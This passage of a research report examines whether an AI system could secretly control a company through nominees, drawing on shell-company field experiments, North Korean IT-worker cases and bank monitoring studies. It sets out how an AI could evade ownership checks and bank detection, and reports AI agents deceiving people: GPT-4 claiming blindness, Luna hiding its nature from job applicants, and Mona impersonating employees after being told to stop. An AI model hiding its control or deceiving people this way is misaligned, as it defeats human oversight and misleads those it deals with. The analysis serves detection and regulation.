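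Two people coded each reply independently, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. A provider complied fully if it required a notarised or certified copy of a government photo ID, and partially if it asked for weaker identification. It failed to comply if it offered a company without asking for identification. The other two outcomes were a refusal and no reply.

Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for certified identification, and 22% asked for no identification. These shares count refusals as replies, so they understate how lax the willing providers were. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports 2,781 replies, including 747 refusals. Of the 2,034 replies from providers willing to do business, 616 (30%) asked for no identification, and about two-thirds did not ask for certified identification.

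More than half of the emails got no reply, which may have been a cautious way of turning customers away. To check, the team wrote to the silent firms again under a new name, asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that message too, so caution explains little of the silence. Including the unanswered emails, about 8% of enquiries in the international sample and 9% in the American one led to an offer to provide a company without identification.

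Providers in tax havens were the strictest. On average, a customer would have had to approach about 25 of them to get such an offer, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. No provider approached in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made one. In the American sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no identification, and only ten replies included a request for a certified document.

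Since poorer countries did better than rich ones, the cost of checking can't be the main obstacle. Zimmerman draws the same conclusion in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a brief for a network of researchers who run field experiments, and adds that compliance was highest where governments regulated and audited providers. Under the proposals to have professionals vouch for a company's accountable human, a professional whom nobody audits may not check very much.

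### Whether suspicious customers faced more questions

Under FATF's rules, firms should take a "risk-based approach", examining riskier customers more closely. The ordinary customer in the experiment came from one of eight small, rich countries with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. The corruption-risk customer lived in a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. The terrorism-risk customer was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Another customer had an ordinary background but offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

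The table shows how providers in the international sample responded, based on the counts that Findley and colleagues published. The last four columns are shares of the replies.

| Customer | Enquiries | Providers replying | No ID requested | Uncertified ID | Certified ID | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,118 | 55% | 16% | 30% | 34% | 20% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 46% | 19% | 30% | 33% | 18% |
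| Terrorism risk | 425 | 42% | 13% | 26% | 37% | 24% |
| Offered to pay extra | 381 | 50% | 12% | 35% | 28% | 25% |

Findley and colleagues stress that providers were less likely to ask the corruption-risk customer for certified identification than the ordinary one. They did so in 15.2% of all enquiries, compared with 18.9% for the ordinary customer. Most of the difference arose because fewer providers replied to the corruption-risk customer. Among those that replied, the share asking for certified identification was almost the same for both. The evidence that providers ignored the risk is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them laxer.

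This comparison is weaker if the firms that answered a suspicious customer differ from those that answered an ordinary one, as they may. In the book, Findley and colleagues suspect that careful firms dropped out, leaving the less scrupulous ones. If so, some providers reacted to the risk by not replying rather than by asking more questions.

Signs of terrorism risk had a clearer effect. They cut offers to form a company without identification from 8.7% to 5.4% of enquiries in the international sample, and from 11.1% to 5.7% in the American one. Even so, one provider told a terrorism-risk customer it could form the company anonymously for an extra $25.

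Reminding providers of the FATF rule made no significant difference. Mentioning that the IRS enforced disclosure reduced offers without identification from 11.1% to 7.6% in the American sample. Providers seem to have responded more to an agency that could punish them than to an international standard.

### The same test ten years later

Findley and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020–21 with just over 5,400 enquiries. As shares of all enquiries, the preliminary results were no better than the first time.

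| Outcome | First round | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified ID requested | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Uncertified ID requested | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No ID requested | 8.7% | 10.0% |

The average number of providers a customer had to approach before one offered a company without identification fell from 11 to 10. Findley and colleagues think this difference may be too small to mean much. The two groups of providers also differed, because the second search was more thorough and the industry had changed. For example, Mossack Fonseca, the law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers leak, had closed. The results make it hard to argue that checks had improved, though they don't establish that checks got worse.

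Many governments introduced ownership registers between the two rounds. The test could not detect their effect, because it measured whether providers asked for documents, and companies could generally file ownership details with the registers without proof. The 2020–21 results also can't be used to judge Britain's compulsory identity verification, which came later and is a different kind of rule.

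It is not safe to assume that firms will do what a new law requires. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared the behaviour of 1,639 providers from part of the first round with the grades FATF had given their countries. Grades on two of the three relevant standards did not significantly predict whether providers complied. Grades on the third, beneficial ownership, explained less than 4% of the variation. Findley, Gullo and colleagues found a closer link using a broader index of financial secrecy laws, which explained about 17% of the variation between jurisdictions. Firms do seem to be stricter where the law is stricter, but a country's law is a weak predictor of what a particular firm there will ask.

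### Twelve companies and 5,000 banks

A company without a bank account is of limited use, so Findley, Nielson and Sharman also tested banks, in "Banking Bad?". They stopped using invented customers, partly because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), an early draft of the study, describes how they set up a dozen real entities registered in countries that carried different risks.

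Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk comparison. The British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles represented tax havens, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh represented corruption, and Pakistan represented terrorist financing. The team also registered companies in Britain, Delaware and California. One of the two Pakistani entities was still awaiting registration after two years, and the team said so in its emails.

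Research assistants then wrote on the companies' behalf to about 5,000 banks, three times each, and to about 7,000 intermediary firms that help companies open accounts. The bank list covered the headquarters of every bank in SWIFT, the messaging network for international transfers, along with a random sample of branches. The emails described the company as a consultancy, gave its recent revenue and asked what documents the bank would need. Some added a sentence about the rules, and some said the owner would not disclose his identity.

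Banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails, or 22.7%. This low rate was expected, because about three-quarters of banks had also ignored a harmless enquiry the team sent beforehand. Researchers telephoned 95 of the banks that had not replied but could not get through to most of them.

The banks that replied treated high-risk and low-risk companies much alike. They refused the Pakistani entities and the emails insisting on secrecy more often, but banks still willing to open an account did not check these customers more closely. They seemed to decide whether to take the customer and then follow the same procedure for everyone. Revenue, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million, made no significant difference either. Intermediaries were less sensitive to risk than the banks.

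Findley and colleagues had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, and the scholars expected much larger differences. The team argues that large organisations rely on "scripts", standard responses that employees apply without weighing each case. That would explain the banks' indifference to both risk and revenue, though the experiment did not observe how bank employees made decisions.

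The team's conclusion became milder over time. The 2021 draft calls banks "remarkably insensitive to risk". The abstract of *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, the study's data record, describes banks as moderately responsive to risk, with small effects. In *Banking bad?*, their summary of the published article, Findley, Nielson and Sharman write that banks only marginally distinguished between customers, if at all. The milder wording fits the refusals better, but it still implies that banks show little sign of the risk-based approach that regulators want.

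The assistants who sent the emails represented the companies but did not own them. In about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents, the firm did not specify that the documents had to be the owner's, and would explicitly or implicitly have accepted the representative's. A nominee could have satisfied those firms with a genuine passport, without lying about who owned the company.

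The other two-thirds would have asked for the owner's documents, but the company could have named somebody else as the owner. The experiment did not test whether the firms would have noticed, so it does not show how often they would have found a hidden owner.

### How far email enquiries can be trusted

The team in the first study never bought a company. Some providers that offered one without identification might have asked for a passport before completing the order, and some that asked for a certified passport might have accepted a nominee's. The first possibility would make the study overstate how easily a hidden owner could buy a company, and the second would make it understate this. We can't tell from the enquiries which effect is larger.

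The bank study also measured what banks said they would require, although the team planned to open several accounts later. In a much smaller, earlier project, described in *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies* (2010), Sharman tried to found companies without proving his identity and then to open bank accounts for them. This tested more of the process, but he made too few attempts to give a reliable rate.

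An unsolicited email from abroad is also an unusual way to become a customer. Most banks ignored it, and someone with a local introduction might have been treated very differently. But evidence that doesn't depend on email supports the general finding. The British financial regulator examined banks directly in 2011, and Findley and colleagues report that more than half had failed to carry out the extra checks required for high-risk customers, with some excusing the lapse because the customer was "very nice".

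These enquiries came before Britain's current verification rules and before the EU regulation that takes effect in 2027, so the figures for providers that asked for no identification may be too high for those places today. The problem of checking the wrong person has probably changed less, because a nominee can also pass an identity check.

### How known owners came to light

Collections of past cases are good evidence of how owners hide, but they contain only cases that somebody discovered. The World Bank's *The Puppet Masters* (2011) reviewed about 150 cases of large-scale corruption involving companies or similar legal vehicles. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), by FATF and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, drew on 106 case studies. Findley and colleagues cite both when they call shell companies with bank accounts perhaps the most common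 tool for money laundering and related crimes.

Investigators traced an arms shipment to a company called SP Trading but did not reach the company's owner. In December 2009, Thai special forces seized a cargo plane at Bangkok airport and found 35 tons of North Korean weapons bound for Iran. SP Trading, a New Zealand company, had hired the plane. Its sole director was Lu Zhang, a 28-year-old who had worked as a cook at a Burger King in Auckland. A company formation firm, the GT Group, paid her $15 for each document she signed, and she was the director of scores of other companies.

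Lu apparently knew nothing about the weapons. A New Zealand court convicted her on 74 counts of giving a false address but soon released her. The GT Group had broken no New Zealand law. When Findley and colleagues published their book in 2014, nobody had identified the people behind the shipment.

Today's British checks might have caught Lu's false address, and linked records would have shown how many companies she directed. Either might have led an official to question her, but she didn't know who the owners were, so investigators would have had to get their names from the firm that hired her.

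Criminals can also falsify the register itself. Pape (2026), in *How a fraud ring weaponized New Jersey business filings*, reports that eight people pleaded guilty in an $11 million scheme. The ring changed or invented entries in the business register, then opened accounts in the payee's name at about 30 financial institutions. A bank that checked such a customer against the register would have found a match, because the ring had supplied both sets of information.

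The New Jersey case differs from ordinary hidden ownership because the money had an intended recipient, who would eventually have noticed it was missing. A company that merely conceals its owner may have no victim, so there may be nobody outside it with a reason to complain.

Hidden owners have come to light in several ways:

| Route | Example | What became known |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | The Panama Papers of 2016 | How extensively heads of state and wealthy people used shell companies |
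| Insider or other whistle-blower | Sergei Magnitsky | Russian tax officials' theft of hundreds of millions of dollars through shell companies |
| Victim's complaint | A likely route in frauds such as New Jersey's | Who took the money |
| Criminal investigation | The seizure of SP Trading's cargo | The nominee director, but not the owners |
| Registry or bank check | Bank reports in the FinCEN Files | Which customers and payments had made banks suspicious |

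These categories overlap. The FinCEN Files became public only through a leak in 2020, but the information in them came from bank monitoring. They were confidential reports in which banks had told the US authorities about suspicious payments. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* lists them alongside the Panama, Paradise and Pandora Papers.

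In their first report, Findley and colleagues describe eight well-known cases of shell company abuse, including SP Trading and the arms dealer Viktor Bout. They don't credit a register or a bank's identity check with finding the owner in any of them. But these cases can't show that checks rarely work, because they were chosen to show the harm that shell companies do, and the short accounts often leave out how the investigation began.

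### The missing denominator

Case collections, like banks' counts of forged applications, include only what somebody found. They can't be used alone to calculate a detection rate, because that also requires the total number of owners who were hiding. If the authorities have exposed 100 owners, they have found half of the total if another 100 remain hidden, but only 1% if another 9,900 do.

The known cases also can't show which route works best, because a bank that turns away a suspicious applicant usually leaves no court case to collect. If criminal investigations accounted for 60 of the 100 cases and bank checks for 5, the checks may still have worked many more than five times. Similarly, Pape's figure of about 30 institutions counts only those where the New Jersey ring opened accounts. Calculating how often bank checks failed would also require knowing how many institutions refused.

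Collections of known cases also make detection look easier than it is, because they rarely include owners who use a company for something lawful or for a crime that nobody notices. An owner who uses a company to ship weapons or steal tax money gives investigators a reason to look at it. Findley and colleagues similarly call publicised cases unrepresentative by definition.

A leak of one provider's files could allow an estimate of the share of its hidden owners that the authorities had already found. If the files named 2,000 clients who had unlawfully hidden their ownership, and the authorities knew about 60 of them before the leak, that share would be 3%. Someone would first have to work out which clients had broken the law, since many owners use shell companies legitimately. The estimate also wouldn't apply to other providers, whose clients might be more careful or less interesting to the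 police.

A regulator could also run the controlled trial suggested for invented applicants here, by planting companies whose hidden owners it knew. The field experiments were similar in that the researchers knew the total number of attempts, but they tested only the first exchange of emails. To test monitoring as well, a planted company would have to operate for a year or more.

### How much carries over to an AI

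The experiments suggest that an unusual controller would not by itself lead a bank to look more closely. Banks made little distinction between companies even when the email contained warning signs taken from regulators' manuals. A hidden AI controller would give a weaker signal, or none, because the bank would see an ordinary company and a human representative. If a third of the firms that ask for identification would accept the representative's, an AI could benefit from that as easily as a human owner could.

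When banks did react to risk, they tended to refuse the customer instead of investigating further. If they came to see AI control as a serious risk, they might refuse companies that disclosed it while accepting similar ones that didn't. Honest founders would then have a reason not to disclose it, which would weaken any registration scheme that depended on disclosure. No experiment has tested how banks respond to a company that openly says an AI runs it.

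The offer emailed to a fictitious consultant does not show that an AI could stay hidden. The experimenters had to keep up the pretence for only a few messages, while a hidden controller has to do so for as long as the company operates, through requests for documents, account reviews and disputes with suppliers. The experimenters could also have met a banker or answered the telephone in person if they had needed to.

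The human owners who were never caught are also an unreliable guide to how often the checks would find an AI. If their nominees kept quiet out of personal loyalty or fear, the checks would probably find an AI more often, even if a bank asked the same questions in both cases.

If an AI had used SP Trading to hire the plane, the trail through Lu Zhang would have ended in the same place. But somebody at the GT Group had taken the order for the company and arranged for her to sign. An AI would have needed a similar firm to accept its instructions and keep protecting a client after the police had found the weapons.

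## Whether nominees would work for an AI and keep its secret

Lu Zhang apparently never knew who was behind SP Trading, so she could not have named them. A nominee's ignorance would matter even more if the controller were an AI system, because the nominee could take its instructions for years without learning that it was software.

A nominee for an AI could be knowing, misled or unsuspecting. A knowing nominee knows that an AI makes the company's decisions. A misled nominee believes they are fronting for a human client elsewhere. An unsuspecting nominee thinks the company is an ordinary business and that they are simply its director or manager.

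| Nominee | What they could tell an investigator | What they could not | Reason to keep quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | That an AI runs the company, how it gives instructions, and perhaps who set it up | Possibly where the AI runs, or who else works for it | Pay, and their own legal risk |
| Misled | That they don't make the decisions, and the client's supposed name and messages | That the client is an AI | Pay, legal risk, and perhaps fear of the client |
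| Unsuspecting | Their duties, and the name of whoever they report to | That anyone is hiding anything | None |

Only a nominee who knew she was working for an AI could expose it in a single interview. A misled nominee who confessed would still reveal that the company had given false information about its owner, but the police would then look for a man who doesn't exist. An unsuspecting nominee knows the least but has no reason to hide what she knows. If the bank rang to ask who approves the payments, she would give her boss's name, and she might mention that she had never met him.

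Some nominees would work out more about their client than the AI intended. Knobel recalls in ACAMS Today that OpenAI's GPT-4 once hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and claimed to be blind. A company director would deal with the AI for years, not just for one puzzle, and so would have more time to wonder why the client answers at any hour and never wants to meet.

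An unsuspecting person can be a company's director but can hardly be its owner. Anyone who passes a British identity check as the company's controller, but neither runs it nor receives its profits, must realise that someone else controls it. An AI would therefore normally need at least one knowing or misled person to appear as the owner. A founder who keeps the shares but lets an AI make every decision is also a knowing nominee, even though the register correctly names them as the owner.

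### Americans who fronted for North Korean workers

The closest human parallel is the North Korean IT workers who took remote jobs at American companies under other people's identities. They worked from abroad and relied on paid helpers in the US, who kept the employers' laptops at home so that the workers appeared to be in the country. A US court has sentenced Oleksandr Didenko, who the Justice Department says ran a website where workers abroad could buy or rent stolen identities.

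In April 2026, the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* described a network that Kejia Wang managed in the US. The department's similarly titled May announcement, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, covered two separate cases.

| Facilitators | Employers deceived | Period | Payment to facilitators | Known action by investigators |
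|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and four others | More than 100 | About 2021 to October 2024 | Nearly $700,000 in total | Searches at eight locations in October 2024 |
| Erick Prince | More than 64, in a case with four other defendants | June 2020 to August 2024 | $89,000 | Indictment in January 2025 |
| Matthew Knoot | At least 4 | July 2022 to August 2023 | $15,100 | Search of his home in August 2023 |

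Christina Chapman's scheme reached more employers than any of these. It used 68 stolen identities to defraud 309 American businesses and two international ones, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*. Fortune (2025) reports that she charged the North Koreans $176,850. The authorities raided her house in 2023.

The Justice Department does not explain what first drew investigators to the Wangs, Prince or Knoot. The search of Knoot's home ended his part in the scheme, and the searches in the Wang case turned up more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. But investigators needed some suspicion before these searches, which could have come from an employer, a bank, another case or an informant. The Department does not credit any of these facilitators with coming forward, which is weak evidence that none did.

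The cases are better evidence that people will do such work for modest pay and keep doing it. Knoot received about $1,200 a month and Prince about $1,800, and each later got 18 months in prison. Knoot's payment was about 6% of what the employers paid the workers he helped. After the FBI searched his home, he still lied to investigators and destroyed evidence. Helpers also don't seem hard to replace. The Justice Department (2026) announced sentences for three facilitators in a Georgia case in March, and by May it counted eight such sentences in five months. But these cases probably overstate helpers' loyalty, because a scheme whose helper talked in the first month would have stayed small and might never have led to a press release.

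The helpers differed in how much they knew. Kejia Wang knew that one of his contacts, a former classmate, was from North Korea. Prince knew that his workers were abroad and using false identities. If he did not know whom they worked for, his position was close to that of the misled nominee. The Justice Department describes the third parties in these schemes as "witting and unwitting".

Catching the helpers did not lead to everyone else's arrest. Eight other defendants in the Wang case were still at large in April 2026, and two North Koreans in Prince's case are fugitives. Investigators could name them, and the State Department offered a reward of up to $5 million for information. If the controller had been an AI, the helpers might have been able to give investigators only a false name.

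The comparison with an AI is imperfect, partly because a state run by people backed the workers. Kejia Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme. An AI could not attend such a meeting in person, and it has no existing personal ties, such as former classmates, to draw on.

Most of the North Koreans also wanted jobs rather than companies. An employer deals with its staff regularly, wants its equipment back and can complain when it finds out. A company with a hidden controller may have nobody in that position. But Prince used his own company to supply workers, and the Wangs set up three shell companies with no employees or operations, whose accounts received millions of dollars from the deceived employers. Having real people with American addresses behind the companies was evidently enough to keep such accounts open for some time.

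The facilitators were also committing crimes from the start, which gave them a strong reason to say nothing. Somebody who fronts for an AI running a lawful business has less to lose by mentioning the arrangement to a friend.

### People whom AI agents have hired

People will knowingly work for an AI, at least when a human company guarantees their pay. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market, run by an agent named Luna. The startup's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed the lease, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave Luna a debit card. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed candidates and hired three people at $22 to $24 an hour, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. Luna also hired painters, instructed them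 by phone and paid them afterwards, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*.

According to Ryan, in *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?*, Luna did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, because it reasoned that disclosing this would "likely deter good applicants". The interviews lasted only 5 to 15 minutes. To verify the business on job sites, Luna uploaded the company's genuine articles of incorporation, which did not show who would conduct the interviews.

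The staff later talked freely about their boss. Felix Johnson, one of the three, discussed working for Luna with the New York Times soon after the shop opened. Another worker told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity". As far as these accounts show, neither had been asked to keep a secret, so there is better evidence that they would work for an AI than that they would conceal one.

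Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone in the shop. When one worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, the lab had to tell Luna to look up the attendance policy that it had written and lost track of. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna then recommended dismissal, and that humans reviewed and carried out the recommendation. This is hard to reconcile with Petersson's claim that such businesses have no human decision-makers, which Lichtenberg (2026) reported in June in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Luna made most of the daily decisions, but people at the lab could and did step in.

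The agent at the lab's café in Stockholm did conceal that it was an AI. The agent, Mona, handles hiring and stock while human baristas serve the coffee, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the name of a real Andon employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After being told to stop, it did so again under another colleague's name, as PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports. Neither employee had agreed to this. Someone whose name was used this way would have good reason to object if they found out, and an official who phoned them could uncover the deception by accident.

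RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026 for AI agents to hire people, has a much larger pool of workers, but it is less clear who employs them. More than 776,000 people have signed up, by the platform's own count. The agents usually act for a company or developer, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), and heise online's *Rent a human* notes that humans post tasks there too.

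*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks visible on the site on 20 February. Software had submitted at least 99 of them, but the site's data labelled the poster as human for 300 of the 303, including all 99, so workers could not reliably tell whether software had posted a task. The researchers could not tell whether a human was directing the software. Somebody must be legally responsible for each task, but a worker who wanted to complain might not know whom to name.

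Few of these people had got work. The 303 tasks offered 12,049 places, and almost all were empty. One of the researchers completed a small task as part of the application and was neither accepted nor paid. Still, some people on the site seem willing to front for a stranger. Four tasks sought someone to stand in for another person professionally, including one that offered $60 an hour and required discretion. A related posting drew 72 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar do not establish that an AI was behind any of the four tasks. Neither their study nor the reports on Andon Labs describe an AI hiring someone to act as a company's owner or director.

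### If the nominee keeps the company

An AI that hires a nominee cannot take them to court. A human client can normally ask a judge to enforce an agreement under which the nominee holds the shares on the client's behalf, but an AI cannot hold rights under such an agreement. A nominee who is the sole shareholder on paper could replace the directors and pay themselves the company's money as a dividend. As long as they paid the company's taxes and creditors, they would legally be an owner running their own company.

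Suppose a nominee earns £12,000 a year and the company holds £200,000. If the nominee discounts future income by 10% a year, that income, if it continued indefinitely, is worth £120,000 today (12,000 ÷ 0.1), so the nominee would gain more by taking the company's money. If a human owner had an even chance of recovering the money, through the courts or by threats, the expected gain from taking it would fall to £100,000, and the nominee would do better to stay loyal. An AI with no chance of recovering anything would have to pay more than £20,000 a year to keep the nominee loyal, and that figure would rise with the company's assets.

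The North Korean cases suggest that this problem is less severe than the calculation implies. The workers could hardly have sued the Wangs in an American court either. The two men had set up the accounts that received millions from the employers, yet much of the money reached the people abroad. The prospect of further payments, personal ties or fear may have stopped the Wangs from keeping it all. An AI could offer further payments, but would find it much harder to form personal ties.

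An AI might be able to deter theft by nominees who don't know that it is an AI. A nominee who believes the client is a human, perhaps a dangerous one, would be as wary of stealing from the AI as from a person. An unsuspecting director with no shares would assume that a real owner was watching and would sue. Both would act as if the AI had powers it lacks, and neither could tell the police that it was an AI. The threat of betrayal is therefore greatest from nominees who know the client is an AI and understand that nobody can sue them.

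Bayern's company without members would have no shareholder who could keep the company for themselves, because its operating agreement binds the company itself to follow the software. But if a manager stole from the company, someone would have to sue in its name and rely on that agreement, which would show the judge that software was in charge. This arrangement would therefore suit an AI that operates openly better than one trying to hide its control.

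Nominees might also distrust the AI. They cannot sue it for unpaid fees, and suing the company might mean suing a business with no other listed owner. They would probably want to be paid in advance, which would make it easier for them to take the fee and leave.

A nominee could profit by taking the company from the AI, but this may not expose the arrangement, because the nominee would have no reason to report how they got the company. The AI would lose control and the ownership register would become accurate, but no official would learn that it had been wrong. Theft by nominees could therefore shorten the time that AIs secretly control companies without helping the authorities find more of them.

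### Whether insiders would still talk

Disclosure by insiders is one of the main ways hidden human owners come to light, although nobody has measured what share of cases it accounts for. A company run by an AI may have fewer insiders. Petersson told Fortune that he expects competition from "AI-first companies that basically have no humans in them at all". If each person who knew the secret had a 2% chance of disclosing it in a given year, independently of the others, a company with 20 such people would have a 33% chance of exposure that year, and a company with two would have about a 4% chance.

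According to JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen warned about forty years ago that a company could lose all its humans without anyone noticing, since its products and paperwork would look the same. For now, physical work still requires people. Luna needed painters, a contractor and shop staff, any of whom could have grown curious about a boss they only ever heard on the phone. An AI running a purely online business would avoid most of these encounters.

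People who know that an AI controls the company might be more inclined to talk than a cousin acting as nominee for a human owner, because they owe the AI no family loyalty and newspapers would want the story. Those most likely to know are the founders and the engineers who set up the system. Founders have the most to lose if the company closes, so an engineer who has left on bad terms has less reason to keep the secret.

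A nominee's tip would be of limited use to the authorities if the company had done nothing else wrong, because control by an AI does not by itself justify a suspicious activity report. The tip would be much more useful if the law required AI-run companies to register.

If a misled nominee says that a client gives all the instructions, a bank or investigator could still learn something by asking when the nominee last met that client in person. An AI's nominee would have no meeting to describe unless the AI had hired someone to pose as the client. Many honest people have never met the person they work for, so the lack of a meeting would justify little more than further questions.

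Human insiders would probably remain the most direct way to expose a company that its founder handed over to an AI, or any AI-run business with enough staff who know that they work for an AI. They would be much less useful if the AI acted through one or two misled nominees. Under questioning, those nominees could reveal that someone else controlled the company, but investigators would need other evidence to discover that the controller was an AI.

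## Whether an AI-run company would look abnormal to its bank

A company's bank sees every payment through the account and some of the online behavior of the person or software making it. From this data, the bank might be able to detect that an AI system makes the company's decisions, even if nobody there can or will reveal it. This would require AI control to leave traces in the account that ordinary companies rarely leave, and the bank to be looking for them.

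### From alert to report

Most monitoring starts with fixed rules. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of the Singapore bank OCBC, gives the example of a rule that flags a customer who makes more than a set number of payments to new payees within a set number of days. Statistical models combine many such measures. OCBC's model uses 280, including the ratio of money coming in to money going out, how often funds pass straight through the account, and whether the past week differs from the past six months. A 2025 review, *Tracking financial crime through code and law*, describes the move from rules to machine learning as still largely an aspiration.

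An analyst then reviews the alert and, according to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), decides whether it has an innocent explanation, calls for continued monitoring or needs a full investigation. The customer's file helps the analyst decide by recording their industry, the bank's notes from when the account opened and any earlier alerts. The bank may also question the customer before deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report.

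### False alarms and missed cases

Estimates of how many alerts are false vary widely. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*, a software vendor's blog post, cites a 2025 study by the consultancy Everest Group in which 2% to 4% of alerts led to a suspicious activity report. Liminal's *The State of AML Compliance in 2026*, an industry survey, found that a quarter of banks had a false-positive rate above 40%, which implies that most did not. The two sources can't be measuring the same thing, because if every alert that didn't lead to a report counted as false, the Everest Group figures would give a false-positive rate of 96% to 98%.

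OCBC's figures are better documented. Its model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts can investigate about 100. The model looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. Analysts confirmed 61% of alerts as mules under the old rules and 89% under the model. Monthly alerts also rose from 211 to 302, so confirmed mules must have roughly doubled, from about 129 to about 269. These figures don't show how many mules the model missed.

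*Project Hertha*, a simulation by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, gives some idea of how many illicit accounts banks miss. It generated a year of payments for 1.8 million artificial bank accounts, about 1% of which took part in money laundering. When the simulated banks flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts, they found 44% of the illicit ones. They flagged about as many accounts as were illicit, so more than half of the flags must have been wrong. The simulation covered only retail payments and did not include business accounts.

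Few suspicious activity reports start a criminal investigation. US financial institutions filed 4.8 million of them in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Of the investigations that the criminal arm of the IRS opened that year, 11.7% began with a filing from a financial institution or other business, and 89.3% of those filings were suspicious activity reports, so about one investigation in ten began with such a report.

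Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, estimates that the IRS opened about 2,631 investigations in the year, about 275 of which began with a suspicious activity report. That is one investigation for every 17,000 or so reports. Anthony writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and wants Congress to repeal the reporting law. The ratio also understates how useful the reports are, because it leaves out investigations by every other agency. FinCEN does not publish how many FBI investigations began with a report.

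Reports help much more often once an investigation is under way. In 88.6% of the cases the IRS opened, the main subject already appeared in at least one filing. This is little help against a hidden AI controller with a lawful business, because nobody would be investigating the company.

### What a lawful business would show

The warning signs in Project Hertha include large cash deposits, round sums, money that leaves soon after it arrives, and sudden changes in how new accounts are used. Another sign, used in OCBC's model, is that a customer deals with people the bank has already reported. These are all signs of crime, and an AI that sells real services at ordinary prices has no need to produce any of them.

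If an AI secretly ran a translation agency, customers would pay the agency's invoices, and the agency would pay freelancers, taxes, software subscriptions and a fee to its director. These payments would match what the agency had told the bank about its business. A comparison with other agencies might show that it spends unusually little on wages, but the same would be true of a business run by a human translator who works alone and uses AI for first drafts.

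A bank could try to build a model to detect AI control instead of crime, but it would have few examples to train it on. The BIS Innovation Hub found that detection models worked best when trained on confirmed past cases and were far less effective without them. OCBC had 1,680 confirmed mules to train on. No comparable set of confirmed hidden AI controllers appears to exist. Banks could train a model on accounts that customers openly let AI agents operate, but it would learn to recognise automation, which many human-run companies also use.

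### Speed, hours and writing style

An AI can make a decision in seconds, but the bank sees only the arrival time of the payment instruction. A payment for an invoice due on the 30th looks the same whether a person approved it after a week's thought or software approved it instantly. Speed would be more noticeable in replies to the bank's questions. Consistently full and accurate answers within a minute would be unusual for a small company, although they might only mean that the company uses an AI assistant for correspondence.

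Activity at all hours is also weak evidence that an AI runs a company. Online shops take orders through the night, accounting software often sends payments in batches outside office hours, and a company with customers in Singapore and São Paulo has reason to be active at any time. Round-the-clock activity would be more surprising if the company had told the bank that it was a local business with one employee who approved every payment by hand.

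A company's writing style would probably not show its bank that an AI runs it. The bank sees little of the company's writing beyond payment references and messages to customer service, and many people now use the same language models to write their emails. Style could be more useful for linking companies to each other, because text from one model can be very uniform. If thirty supposedly unrelated customers answered a bank's questions in nearly the same words, the bank would have reason to ask whether they had a common controller, though a shared accountant might have written the answers.

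### Telling agents from people online

Session behaviour is the best-studied of these signals. It covers how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse on a website. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of the kind that websites use to tell humans from bots. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which the AI model Claude carried out web tasks through browser-automation software, and compared these with recordings of humans and simulated data for conventional bots.

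Three of the four detectors misclassified many of the agents as human, with error rates of 30.0%, 34.5% and 39.1%. The fourth detected every agent, but the researchers consider its success brittle because it relied on features that agents happened to share with bots. When they added "AI agent" as a third category, the detectors they retrained detected every agent, even in sessions altered to look more human.

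The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms, read articles and logged in to websites. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the tasks. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) avoided this problem by giving seven AI browsing agents and 56 students the same three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Its classifier had to identify each visitor as human or as a particular agent.

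The table gives the classifier's F1 scores, which combine the share of its identifications that were correct with the share of cases it found. A perfect score is 1. For the unfamiliar tasks, the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third.

| Evidence used | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Browser and device details | 0.82 | Not tested |
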